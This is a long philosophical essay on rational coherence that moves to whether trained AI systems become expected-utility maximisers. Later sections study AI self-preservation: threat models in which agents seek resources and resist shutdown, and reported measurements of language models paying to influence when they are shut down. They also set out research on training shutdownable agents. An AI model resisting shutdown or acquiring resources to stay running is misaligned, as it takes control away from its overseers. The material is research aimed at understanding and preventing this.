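Philosophers don't agree on what coherence is. Daoust counts at least 25 proposed requirements in print, and quotes Broome's admission that he has no general method for identifying them. One of Daoust's cases shows how hard it is to find a simple principle behind them. Michelle plans to visit 20 cathedrals but can afford only 19. She expects at least one to be closed, so she intends to visit each one, knowing she won't visit them all. Her intentions can't all succeed, yet the plan is sensible. Some philosophers conclude that intentions come in degrees,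 which would mean replacing the requirements on ordinary intentions with new ones.

Heinzelmann argues that Broome's own requirements can conflict. Agamemnon believes that he ought to sacrifice his daughter, and also that he ought to refrain. These beliefs aren't contradictory, because someone can think that two duties conflict without denying that either is a duty. Enkrasia requires him to intend both, but another requirement forbids contradictory intentions.

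Broome had replied to a similar case that the person can satisfy every requirement by giving up one of the beliefs. Heinzelmann points out that Agamemnon may be unable to give one up, or may have good evidence for both. Broome's theory therefore implies a further requirement, never to believe that one ought to do each of two incompatible things, and Heinzelmann reports that Broome has accepted it. This requirement doesn't mention anything worth wanting, but it implies that believing one faces a genuine moral dilemma is irrational, while many moral philosophers think such a belief can be perfectly rational.

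### Incoherence as a sign of something else

Benjamin Kiesewetter, in *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017), and Errol Lord, in *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018), explain incoherence in terms of the reasons people have for their attitudes. In Daoust's example, Linda believes that she is a bank teller and also that she isn't. Her evidence can't sufficiently support both beliefs, so she has at least one belief she shouldn't have. She doesn't need a separate reason to avoid contradictions, because responding correctly to her evidence would remove this one.

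This explanation provides the guidance that wide-scope requirements lack. Linda should drop whichever belief her evidence doesn't support, and the academic should give up whichever preference has the weakest case. Heinzelmann also prefers this explanation, and describes a volunteer who believes she ought to work for Doctors Without Borders and also ought to work for Amnesty International, but can't do both. If she turns down Doctors Without Borders to work for Amnesty, she doesn't seem irrational. She seems irrational if she keeps putting off the decision while helping at a charity she considers dubious, where volunteers get free cake. In both cases she fails to intend something she believes she ought to do, but she fails for a bad reason only in the second.

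But the explanation covers the academic's circle only if reasons never support circular preferences. If Maurice is right that cowardice counts against staying at home only when the alternative is mountaineering, he could respond to his reasons perfectly and still have circular preferences over the three holidays. Anyone who called him irrational would again need a view about which differences matter. Kiesewetter and Lord can explain why incoherent people should change, but only by relying on claims about what there is reason to believe, want and do.

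In some incoherent combinations, every attitude may have enough support. A traveller may have good enough reasons to spend a week in Rome, and good enough reasons to spend the same week in the mountains. Either intention would be fine on its own, but it would be irrational to have both. The traveller's reasons don't determine which one to drop. One could reply that intending to go to Rome rules out the mountains and so changes those reasons, but intending to go to the mountains would equally rule out Rome.

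### Coherence as a standard of its own

Nicholas Southwood thinks that the requirements of rationality have authority that doesn't come from other reasons. Leffler (2024) explains in *Rationality, Shmationality* that, on Southwood's view, each of us has a standpoint made up of our beliefs, desires, hopes, goals and values, and things go well or badly relative to it. The requirements apply to us because they are part of what it takes to have a standpoint. If the academic's preferences are incoherent, something has gone wrong from the academic's own point of view.

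Leffler replies by imagining Mercurians, whose desires and values change with fashion or for no reason. One day they feel like a swim and the next like a walk, and nothing matters to them enough to count as a standpoint in Southwood's sense. They are still intelligent and can deliberate about what to do, but Southwood's account doesn't explain why they should be coherent.

In *Fitting Things Together* (2021), Alex Worsnip offers a psychological test for incoherence. A combination of attitudes is incoherent if having those attitudes involves being disposed to give up at least one of them when fully aware of holding them all. For example, someone with two contradictory beliefs would tend to give one up on noticing that she held both. Worsnip can therefore define incoherence without saying what anyone should want.

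People tend to abandon such combinations, but that doesn't show that they ought to. Worsnip also claims that considerations of coherence give us reasons to treat incoherent combinations as off limits when we deliberate. He can therefore answer Kolodny's point about deliberation. Transitivity needn't count for or against contract C, because its role is to remove circular patterns from the list before the academic starts comparing contracts.

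Maurice is harder for Worsnip to classify. Maurice can consider his three preferences together and still be content with them. If he is typical of people with such preferences, Worsnip's test implies that the combination isn't incoherent, at least under the short description of his holidays. Daoust doubts that any account of this type covers every requirement of coherence that philosophers have proposed.

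### Kant's test and the missing deposit

In a passage Leffler quotes, Broome suggests another way to defend the authority of rationality. If nobody could be an agent without being rational, perhaps agents can't avoid treating rationality as normative, and someone might build on this to show that it is normative. Immanuel Kant made the best-known attempt to derive binding requirements from the nature of a rational agent. He held that agents must act only on principles that could become universal laws.

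In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant imagines a man who has resolved to increase his wealth by every safe means. The man holds a deposit whose owner has died without leaving any record of it. Kant asks whether there could be a law that everyone may deny having received a deposit when nobody can prove it was made. He answers that the law would destroy itself, because there would be no deposits.

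Kant's test resembles a coherence requirement, because it doesn't name anything that people ought to want. G. W. F. Hegel objected that the test fails for this reason. A world without deposits, or even without property, isn't contradictory. Keeping the money contradicts something only if we already think that property ought to exist and that people ought to respect it. In the *Philosophy of Right* (1821), Hegel called Kant's principle an empty formalism.

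Christine Korsgaard interprets Kant without assuming that property is valuable. She locates the contradiction in the man's purpose. He wants to get rich by keeping a deposit, but if everyone acted as he does, nobody would have given him one. What the test forbids then depends on what the man is trying to do, much as what Gustafsson's ban on cycles forbids depends on what the academic cares about. The test therefore does not rule out keeping the money in order to put an end to deposits, since that purpose would be achieved if everyone did the same.

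How we describe the man's principle also matters. Suppose he says that his principle is to deny unrecorded deposits only if the owner died on the last Tuesday in March. If everyone did that, very few deposits would disappear, and people would go on making them. This is the same move as splitting Maurice's holiday into two outcomes. A Kantian can reply that the date has nothing to do with why the man keeps the money, since he would have kept it if the owner had died on a Wednesday. That seems right for this man, but the reply depends on evidence about his motives and wouldn't work against someone who really did care about the date.

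### Norms that come with being an agent

Even if the test has content, someone might ask why they should pass it. Korsgaard's answer belongs to a family of theories called constitutivism, which derive the authority of norms from what it takes to be an agent. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* compares agency to chess. The rules and the aim of checkmate define chess and also determine which moves are good. In Korsgaard's theory, the corresponding standards for agency are Kant's universal-law test and the principle of taking the means to one's ends. She argues that we can't opt out of agency as we can opt out of chess, because choosing not to act is itself an action.

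Other constitutivists derive less from agency. David Velleman holds that every action aims partly at making sense of oneself. Dreier holds that being an agent involves a disposition to do what one acknowledges is a means to getting what one desires. A theory as modest as Dreier's might justify some requirements of coherence without deriving morality from them.

All these theories have to explain how agents can fail. If nothing counted as an agent unless it satisfied a norm, no agent could ever violate that norm, and the norm would be like the orders of Saint-Exupéry's king, who commands only what would happen anyway. The usual solution is to say that agents must satisfy the norm to some extent, and are better agents the more fully they satisfy it. *Agency’s Constitutive Normativity* (2019) notes that Korsgaard accepts that agency comes in degrees, but still finds a tension in her theory,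 because the same norms have to describe what agents do and prescribe what they should do.

Because agency comes in degrees, the academic is a difficult case for constitutivists. Someone with one circular set of preferences can still hold down a job, make plans and keep promises, so they are plainly an agent. Perhaps they would be a slightly better agent without the circle. But if they can remain an agent with it, the fact that they are an agent doesn't show that they ought to remove it.

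### The shmagent

David Enoch objected in 2006 that constitutivism fails even if it is right about what agency involves. The rules of chess determine the correct move, but they bear on what someone should do only if that person has a reason to play. If the building is about to collapse, a player should leave, whatever the correct move is. Enoch thinks the same is true of agency. He imagines a shmagent, a being very similar to an agent but without whatever constitutivists say is essential to agency. The shmagent doesn't mind failing to be an agent, and asks why it should become one. Any reason to become one can't come from the norms of agency, because the shmagent isn't yet subject to them.

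Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two respects. First, every other activity we can choose to take part in is also an exercise of agency. Second, we can step outside chess to ask whether to play, but we can't step outside agency to ask whether to be agents, because asking for reasons and assessing them is what agents do. A shmagent that asks for a reason is therefore already an agent, and one that only recites the words of Enoch's objection, without asking for a reason, poses no challenge.

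Enoch anticipated that someone might take part in agency without accepting its aims, like a person who plays chess half-heartedly. Ferrero says this person is pretending to play chess for some other purpose, perhaps because someone is holding a gun to their head. People pretend intentionally and for reasons, so nobody could merely pretend to be an agent.

Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, agrees that the objection fails but denies that agency is inescapable, since we escape it whenever we fall asleep. We can leave it deliberately only by acting, but an office isn't a prison just because we have to do something in it before we can leave. An agent can sensibly ask whether to take an anaesthetic, or to jump on a grenade to save others. The norms of agency may favour doing so, and they keep their authority even when following them means ceasing to be an agent.

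Silverstein thinks a shmagent can't sensibly ask the question. Only beings that can act for reasons have reasons for action, and if constitutivists are right about agency, a being that lacks the essential features of agency can't act for reasons. Squirrels do many things, but in Silverstein's view they have no reasons to do them. Calling the shmagent's behaviour "shmaction" doesn't give the shmagent reasons, just as inventing a word for what rocks do wouldn't give rocks reasons.

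*Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* grants that the shmagent's question makes sense but denies that constitutivists need to answer it. A hundred objects can be red because of their surfaces, without any other red thing making them red. Similarly, facts about agency might explain why agents have certain reasons, without any further reason to be an agent. But this shows only that such an explanation is possible, and the paper acknowledges that constitutivists still have to show how a standard of good agency gives anyone a reason to act.

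These replies are fairly convincing as a defence against Enoch, but they do little to support transitivity. Ferrero understands agency as the capacity to shape one's conduct in response to reasons, and to ask for reasons and give them. The academic has this capacity, and can give an intelligible reason for each of the three preferences. Ferrero deliberately leaves aside whether anyone can derive substantive norms from the nature of agency. If we add transitive preferences to the definition, agency will guarantee transitivity, but someone could then ask for a reason without being an agent in this sense, and the academic could ask why they should be one.

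### Norms that seem to come from outside

Tenenbaum (2019), in *Formalism and constitutivism in Kantian practical philosophy*, accepts that the inescapability of agency answers some versions of Enoch's objection. But he thinks that constitutivism still leaves people alienated from the norms of agency, because it doesn't adequately connect those norms with the particular ends that people pursue. The academic, for instance, wants a good job and has never set out to be an agent. If told that agency requires giving up one of the preferences, the academic may feel that this requirement has nothing to do with them.

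Tenenbaum's remedy is formalism, which he finds in Kant. A principle is formal if it doesn't depend on what the agent happens to desire. Logic offers a rough comparison, since people who avoid contradictions while working out a train timetable aren't pursuing consistency as a second goal alongside catching the train. If practical principles are related to our ends in the same way, following them needn't feel like serving an alien purpose. Tenenbaum concludes that constitutivism is best understood as a consequence of formalism.

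This would explain why the requirements have authority, but Hegel's question about what they forbid remains. Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, also wants to explain why norms have authority over us, and he lists two problems for Kantian theories that start from agency. The first is that nobody can derive determinate norms from agency, and the second is that a conception of agency that considers individuals in isolation can't account for the social character of morality. Samuel proposes a social conception of agency, which he thinks is better suited to the second problem. The academic's circle involves only one person, so it raises the first problem. A purely formal principle can forbid the circle only after something has determined that contract A is the same outcome each time.

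### Agents with one exception

Leffler applies Enoch's objection to coherence. He imagines beings that never had the psychology constitutivists describe, so they have nothing to escape from. His Martians have only beliefs and desires, with no separate capacity to form intentions. His Saturnians have single states that both represent a fact and move them to bring it about. Both are intelligent, reflect on what they do and prefer some ways of behaving to others. If the requirement to take the means to one's ends comes from the nature of intention, it doesn't apply to them. But they can still have ends and fail to take the available means, and Leffler thinks this is as much a failing in them as in us.

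Constitutivists could give one explanation for humans and another for Martians. Leffler objects that such a theory would be needlessly complicated and would need a new explanation for every new kind of mind.

His other argument addresses constitutivists who say that we should be agents because agency is valuable. Consider a being that always takes the means to its ends, except at 2 a.m. on Tuesdays. It isn't fully committed to the norm, but it is hard to see what value of agency it misses. It can even be better to violate the norm, as when a burglar will kill your family unless you have an irrational combination of attitudes. These constitutivists have to show that the value of agency supports the norm itself and not a similar norm with useful exceptions.

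Silverstein's reply to Enoch works less well against this being. He argued that something without the essential features of agency would hardly resemble an agent, and would be more like an animal driven by its desires. That may be true of a being that can't act for reasons, but it isn't true of one that is peculiar for only one hour a week, or of an academic with one circular set of preferences.

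The burglar case is weaker. A perfectly coherent person could decide to become incoherent for an hour to save their family, just as Silverstein's agent could decide to take an anaesthetic. The fact that coherence sometimes has bad consequences doesn't show that it lacks authority. But constitutivists can say this only if the authority of coherence doesn't depend on how much good it does.

Leffler's argument also assumes that the requirements of coherence should bind every sufficiently sophisticated being. He acknowledges at the end that constitutivists could drop this assumption and hold that the requirements bind some agents but not others, perhaps including the vast majority of human beings. This position may well be defensible, but it gives up the claim that coherence has authority over every agent regardless of what it values, and that claim made coherence look different from an ordinary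 set of values.

### A system that chooses but may not be an agent

Suppose a purchasing program picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and spends a cent on each swap. Its owner is losing money and so has a reason to repair it. Whether the program itself ought to be different is a separate question.

On Silverstein's view, whether a program ought to be coherent depends on whether it can act for reasons. If it can't, it has no reason to be coherent and no reason to remain as it is. Being extremely good at choosing contracts wouldn't change this, because the view concerns how behaviour comes about, not how successful it is. But Silverstein notes that some philosophers count any behaviour that comes from a belief and a desire as action for a reason. If they are right, and the program has beliefs and desires, it could have reasons even though it isn't an agent in Korsgaard's or Velleman's sense.

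Kolodny's core requirements apply only to something that has beliefs about its reasons. A program without such beliefs can't violate those requirements, however often it goes round the circle. Kiesewetter and Lord would treat the circle as a sign that the program is responding badly to its reasons, but only if it has reasons and some access to them. Southwood's account requires that things can matter to the program.

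Worsnip's account suggests testing whether the program tends to give up one of its three choices when it is shown all of them together. If it doesn't, either its combination of states isn't incoherent or those states aren't preferences in the sense that ours are. A tendency to revise wouldn't prove that the program has preferences, since a programmer could have added a rule that deletes one choice from any circular set of choices.

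Ferrero's parrot is a more pressing comparison for a language model, which can produce arguments as well as choices. He thought that something indifferent to the norms of agency could pass for an agent for long only under extraordinary circumstances. A language model can discuss reasons for hours, so we can't assume that whatever does this is taking part in the way a person does. If the model shapes its conduct by the reasons it discusses, Ferrero's argument treats it as an agent, and the norms of agency apply to it. If it doesn't, the question "Why should I be coherent?" in its output challenges those norms no more than the parrot's recitation does. His argument doesn't determine which description is correct.

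Leffler's Martians show that a system might lack intentions, or whatever else a philosopher's definition of agency requires, and still have knowledge, deliberate and prefer some outcomes to others. Failing the definition therefore need not settle whether the system ought to be coherent. If we think it ought to be, we need an explanation that doesn't rest on the definition, and if we think it needn't be, we have accepted that coherence is required of some choosers and not others. If coherence is worth having only for its benefits, a designer may do better to build a system that is coherent with exceptions.

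## Whether training will make an agent coherent, and about what

In 2007 and 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that capable AI systems would come to maximise expected utility, because any other way of choosing would expose them to losses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, developed the argument in 2015 and 2019. It is a prediction, so it doesn't depend on whether a machine ought to be coherent. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs the reasoning, which we can split into three steps:

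1. *From losses to axioms.* An agent that violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms will sometimes take a loss it could have avoided. Capable agents don't take avoidable losses, so they satisfy the axioms.
2. *From axioms to a utility function.* An agent that satisfies the axioms acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.
3. *From a utility function to goals.* An agent that maximises expected utility pursues recognisable goals, and for most goals it helps to gather resources and to stay switched on.

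The argument is attractive because it seems to let us predict how a machine will behave before anyone has built it, without assuming anything about what the machine wants.

### From losses to axioms

Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems" in support of the first step. Thornley, writing as EJT, checked the cited theorems and found none that derives the axioms from avoiding losses. Several, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, are representation theorems with no premise about losses. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they apply to degrees of belief. Someone who is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't might pay 60 cents for each of two bets, one paying a dollar if it rains and the other a dollar if it doesn't. She would then lose 20 cents whatever the weather. But she could correct her probabilities and still have circular preferences.

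The Complete Class Theorem comes closest to showing that losses will make an agent coherent. A policy is dominated if some other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. By the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some assignment of positive probabilities to all the circumstances. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive, so it can't show that losses will lead to such preferences.

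Omohundro overlooks completeness in his derivation. As Thornley explains, this led him to treat an absence of cycles as if it were a full ranking. The owner of the Fabergé egg has no cyclic preferences, but doesn't rank the egg against the wedding album either. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments are more careful, but an artificial agent might not satisfy their premises, and one with gaps in its preferences could follow Thornley's policy.

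Bales suspects that the case for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model behaviour. He objects instead to the case for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and would take B over any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. If A minus a penny is still better than B, the agent will pay a penny to remove a 10% chance of C, or even a one-in-a-billion chance. This is odd, but the penny always removes some risk, so the agent never takes a sure loss. Bales imagines a system that counts suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It might assign infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people and accept a loss to avoid any chance of it, and it isn't clear that training would remove this disposition.

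The first step also depends on capable systems avoiding the losses that their preferences expose them to. This is somewhat plausible, since developers work to make their systems competent and abandon the ones that aren't. But Bales points out that competition hasn't eliminated incoherence from companies. On a board of three, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. Each member has a consistent ranking, but the board's majority votes form a cycle. Boards still use majority voting, presumably because hardly anyone exploits the cycle or because voting has other advantages.

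Immunity to money pumps is less beneficial than it looks. A trader can exploit circular preferences only by knowing about them and having the right goods to offer. A fraudster can lie instead, which works just as well on a coherent victim. Making a system's preferences coherent also takes effort that could instead go into teaching it how financial markets work.

An incoherent system also would not always want to make itself or its successors coherent. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and designs a successor that ranks A above B and B above C. The successor will pay to swap C for A, even though the first system prefers C. Bales concludes that training will probably push systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they meet often or in which someone is likely to exploit them. This is plausible, but much weaker than the claim that they will satisfy the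 axioms.

### From axioms to a utility function

The second step is a theorem, so the only doubt is how much it establishes. It guarantees that a utility function can describe the agent's choices, not that the agent contains one or calculates with it. It also requires the axioms to hold for every lottery the agent could face, which may be more than any computer can manage. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a 2022 result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that comply with the axioms. An agent with such a utility function can either maximise it approximately and sometimes violate the axioms, or obey the axioms and stop trying to maximise it even approximately. If the agent cares about its original goals, it may do better to be occasionally incoherent.

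Bales thinks expected utility can still be a good model of a system that approximates it. Calculating expected utility also becomes feasible if the system represents the world coarsely enough. But a coarse representation treats some different outcomes as the same, and coherence doesn't determine which differences the system should ignore.

### From a utility function to goals

Rohin Shah objected to this step in 2018 because any policy fits some utility function. Richard Ngo made a similar objection in 2019. Bales agrees with both, and adds that we have as much freedom in attributing beliefs as in attributing utilities. A man who drinks from a muddy puddle may want only good health, if he believes that mud cures disease. To predict anything, we have to limit both the beliefs and the utilities that we may attribute to the system.

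Bales suggests looking for those limits in the way developers build AI systems now, or in a tendency for successful agents to have simple goals. Suppose a system gets one unit of utility for every game of chess that anyone wins, at any time and place. There is always another game to win, so the system has a use for more resources and a reason to stay in operation. This is close to the conclusion Omohundro and Yudkowsky wanted. But it depends on an assumption about the goal rather than on coherence, since an agent that pursued the same goal a little inconsistently would also have a use for resources. Bales wonders whether knowing a system's goals would be more informative than the expected-utility model.

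### Pressure from existing concerns

Katja Grace thinks that Shah's objection proves less than people take it to, because it is about what is logically possible, while forecasting is about what is probable. In Grace's example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for roughly what they first had for $5. The assistant might have wanted exactly this sequence. But if the mechanism behind its choices favours memberships, better memberships and saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, the assistant is wasting money that it is disposed to save.

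Grace expects a system that corrects conflicts among its choices to end up with values close to those it started with. If its choices treat a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on a figure such as twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting one particular sequence of red and blue balls, or wanting to ride a dolphin. Grace also thinks a consistent system will usually pursue its goals more forcefully, because it wastes less effort undoing its own work.

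The pressure toward coherence can act through the agent, through the people and processes that produce it, or through competition with other agents. Only the first route requires the agent to notice the conflict, because a developer can retrain an agent that hasn't noticed it, and a rival can outcompete one.

A developer may train an agent to correct its view of which differences are important, rather than to make it coherent. Suppose you would never pay more than $13 for a red ball, but your assistant pays $15 on Tuesdays because it values Tuesday's red balls more. The assistant is coherent, but you would still want to retrain it because you don't think the day matters.

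The pressure toward coherence may still be weak. Humans still make the choices Allais described after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, though Grace notes that computers have sometimes quickly achieved what took humans that long. The argument may not apply at all to a system with nothing like preferences. If the pressure does act, its effect depends on what the system already cared about, and for a learned agent that depends on training.

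### Which differences a system learns

During training, the reward determines which outcomes count as better, and the training data determine which situations the agent encounters. Neither determines what the agent will do in a new situation. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár modelled this uncertainty by assuming that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that would make it perform optimally in training.

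*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) considers an agent that reaches a new state in which one action shuts it down permanently and the others lead to places it has never visited. Any reward function that favours shutting down can be changed by swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for some state that the agent can keep returning to. If the agent cares enough about the future, the new function favours staying on. Both functions fit the training equally well, so they are equally likely. If there are many states to swap with, most of the possible reward functions favour staying on.

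This argument uses the relabelling of outcomes to predict how a trained agent will behave. Shuffling the outcomes doesn't affect coherence, so coherence can't make one reward function more likely than another. Krakovna and Kramár assume that training can't either, except in the states the agent visited during training. Thorstad finds this implausible. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time will probably not steal it, because they have learned about theft. A language model likewise learns to represent features such as theft and danger and to respond to them. A model that wouldn't help someone steal a garden snake is unlikely to help them steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values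 is little evidence of how the agent will behave.

The features that a system learns therefore determine which outcomes it treats as different, which is the role Broome gave to justifiers. Which outcomes a machine treats as different is a matter of fact, and researchers can investigate it by changing one feature at a time and observing whether the machine's choices change.

But the system may not learn the features its designers intended. If every theft in the training data involved a locked cage, the system might have learned only to leave cages alone, and nothing it learned would stop it from taking the albino snake. Thorstad accepts that systems perform imperfectly in unfamiliar situations and that current training may include too few requests to shut down. His objection removes a reason to expect most systems to resist shutdown, but it doesn't show that any particular system will have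 learned to comply.

### A penalty for taking risks

Designers can also choose a reward under which an agent loses no reward by violating the usual axioms. In *Absolutist AI*, Mitchell Barrington proposes training systems that refuse to do certain things, such as killing people, however much good would result. The system first estimates how seriously each act is likely to violate a duty, and rounds the estimate so that very small risks count as zero. It compares the expected value of the acts only if the rounded estimates are equal.

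In Barrington's example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver with 100 chambers and one bullet at Amber. If the bullet is in the first chamber, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but not pulling it will let, say, 1,000 other people die. If the bullet is anywhere else, pulling the trigger will only frighten Amber, and nobody else is in danger. The 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero, so Ronnie compares the expected deaths, which are 0.01 if he pulls the trigger and 10 if he doesn't, and he pulls it. But if he knew the bullet was in the first chamber, his duty not to kill would forbid pulling the trigger, and if he knew it wasn't, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. Pulling the trigger when he doesn't know, even though he would refrain whichever he learned, violates the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence.

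Suppose someone will show Ronnie where the bullet is unless he pays a dollar. If he looks, he won't pull the trigger, and the expected number of deaths will be 10, so he pays. He could have looked and pulled the trigger whatever he saw, which would have given the same chance of each result and saved him a dollar. Barrington's general answer to money pumps is that an absolutist doesn't judge acts by their results alone. For Ronnie, killing Amber knowingly is different from taking a small risk of killing her, so the dollar isn't wasted by his own standards.

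Training can build in the same standard. If a painkiller cures headaches but kills half of the patients who take it, an ordinary reward function would reward a medical system for each cure and punish it severely for each death. Barrington would punish the system for prescribing the drug at all, even when the patient recovers. The system then loses no reward by violating the sure-thing principle, so training does not discourage the violation. He also describes a design with two modules, where one proposes actions and the other vetoes those that are too risky. The first module learns that proposing forbidden plans is useless.

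Barrington says that these systems don't maximise expected value, which is true if value depends only on results. But the first design does maximise expected reward, and its reward depends on the risk the system took. If "cured after a 50% risk of death" counts as a different outcome from "cured", the violation disappears, just as the circle in Maurice's preferences disappeared when staying at home was counted as two outcomes. Here the designer draws the distinction, and training on the reward makes the system care about it. Training can therefore make the system more consistent without weakening its constraint.

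This protection lasts only as long as the reward does, and developers may drop the penalty if systems that take more risks are more profitable. Barrington also expects a system to look for loopholes in its duties, and a module that vetoes risky actions can't stop an action whose risk it fails to detect.

### No preference about when to stop

Thornley's proposal for keeping AI systems under control relies on preferential gaps. He considers an agent that can influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. He proves that, under certain conditions, the agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed. The conditions include transitive preferences, backward induction and no concern about tampering with the button as such. Thorstad questions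 this last condition for agents that care what people want. A request to stop gives such an agent a new reason to leave the button alone and evidence that carrying on would be harmful.

If the agent were indifferent about whether the shutdown button is pressed, a slight improvement to either outcome would give it a reason to interfere with the button, whereas a gap in its preferences can survive such an improvement. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, which he calls POST. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent may prefer a productive hour to an idle hour, but it has no preference between any one-hour trajectory and any two-hour trajectory. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* explains the hope that preferences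 within each length will make the agent useful, while the lack of preferences across lengths will stop it from using resources to delay or hasten shutdown.

Researchers train for this with a reward function called DReST, which penalises an agent for choosing the same length again and again. They test the agents in gridworlds, simple mazes in which an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. If Pr(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l, the two measures of success are

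Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) × log₂ Pr(l)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(l) × (expected coins at length l ÷ the most that any policy could expect at length l)

With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is 1 if the agent collects as many coins as it can in whatever time it has.

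The simple agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* learned to be both useful and neutral. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to larger networks and to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. In the version that covers two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they report that the gridworld agents were 11% or 18% more useful in new mazes than agents trained with an ordinary reward, depending on the training algorithm. They also tested the language models on an unfamiliar kind of task, in which the models could pay to change when shutdown happened.

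| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after | Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62, 0.30 | 0.59, 0.01 |
| Llama | 0.42, 0.23 | 0.53, 0.00 |

The training clearly had an effect beyond the tasks the models trained on. But Qwen still assigned an average probability of 30% to paying for something it wasn't supposed to care about, and an agent that faced the choice many times would eventually pay. The models were also small and made isolated choices, so the results are only early evidence about agents that pursue long plans.

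Thorstad's main objection is that neutrality makes an agent less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or two coins in five steps if it delays shutdown. An ordinary agent always delays and gets two coins, while a neutral agent delays half the time and averages 1.5. Both score 1 on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, because it only compares runs of equal length. If the longer run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 and still score 1. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

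The objection is correct, but this drawback is partly deliberate. If 100 coins were enough to make the agent delay shutdown, a large enough prize could make it resist the people who wanted to turn it off. The drawback is harder to accept when the extra time has nothing to do with resisting anyone, as when a system could finish a backup by running for another minute.

Like an ordinary coherence requirement, POST doesn't specify which trajectories are good, but it is substantive in the sense used here because it treats length as special. An agent that satisfies the four axioms will still satisfy them however we relabel the outcomes, but this isn't true of POST. If we swap a one-hour trajectory with a two-hour one in the agent's preferences, the agent may now prefer a trajectory of one length to a trajectory of another. Thornley chose length because he was worried about shutdown.

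Other designers could choose different preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adapts the idea behind POST to an assistant that works in many contexts, such as different users' instructions. If the assistant adds up its rewards across contexts, it has an incentive to steer users towards requests that are easy to satisfy. The paper proposes giving it complete preferences between trajectories with the same schedule of contexts, and none between trajectories with different schedules. The structure is the same as in POST, but preferences are missing between different pairs of trajectories because the designers are worried about a different kind of interference. A designer who wanted an agent to keep running would have no reason to adopt either rule.

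### Reasoning about ends

So far the designers have decided what the system should care about. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, want machines to take part in that decision. They start from Stuart Russell's criticism that if AI systems pursue fixed objectives, we may, like King Midas, get exactly what we ask for and regret it. Russell instead proposes a machine that tries to find out what we want and remains uncertain about it. That uncertainty gives it a reason to ask us and to let us switch it off.

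Wright and Sparks regard this as an improvement, but people sometimes want things that aren't good. They argue that a machine which finds sophisticated means to pointless ends isn't really intelligent, even if the ends are ours. It should be able to consider which ends there is good reason to pursue. They think this would also explain why a machine should be uncertain about its ends, whereas in Russell's proposal the uncertainty is ad hoc. They don't claim that machines have, or will ever have, the freedom that Kant thought morality requires.

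As a proposal about what to build, this addresses whether an agent's goals are worthwhile, which coherence leaves out. The chess maximiser would satisfy expected utility theory however little its victories were worth. As a prediction, it would be much weaker. A machine could be very good at pursuing pointless ends even if we declined to call it intelligent, and nothing in Omohundro's argument suggests that avoiding losses would lead it to better ones.

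A machine that reasons about ends also has to start from some judgements about what matters. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests using formal systems of argument to work out which of a set of judgements someone can hold together. When the judgements conflict, there may be several consistent sets, just as there were several consistent ways to rank the academic's three contracts. The machine would need further reasons to choose between them, and its developers would have to decide which reasons to train it to recognise.

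## What measurements of language models show

Language models make it easy to study which differences between options a learned agent responds to. A researcher can give a model thousands of choices, each in a new conversation, without fatigue or memory of earlier choices affecting the answers. The researcher can use those answers to test the prediction that capable systems will be coherent, provided they have decided which options count as the same.

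### From answers to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they used a procedure that picks the most informative pairs to ask about next. They showed the model each selected pair in both orders and recorded how often it chose each outcome.

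They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and adjusted these numbers until the following formula matched the recorded answers as closely as possible:

P(the model chooses x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts 0 to 50%, 1 to 84% and 2 to 98%. If the average for x is 1 higher than the other average and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

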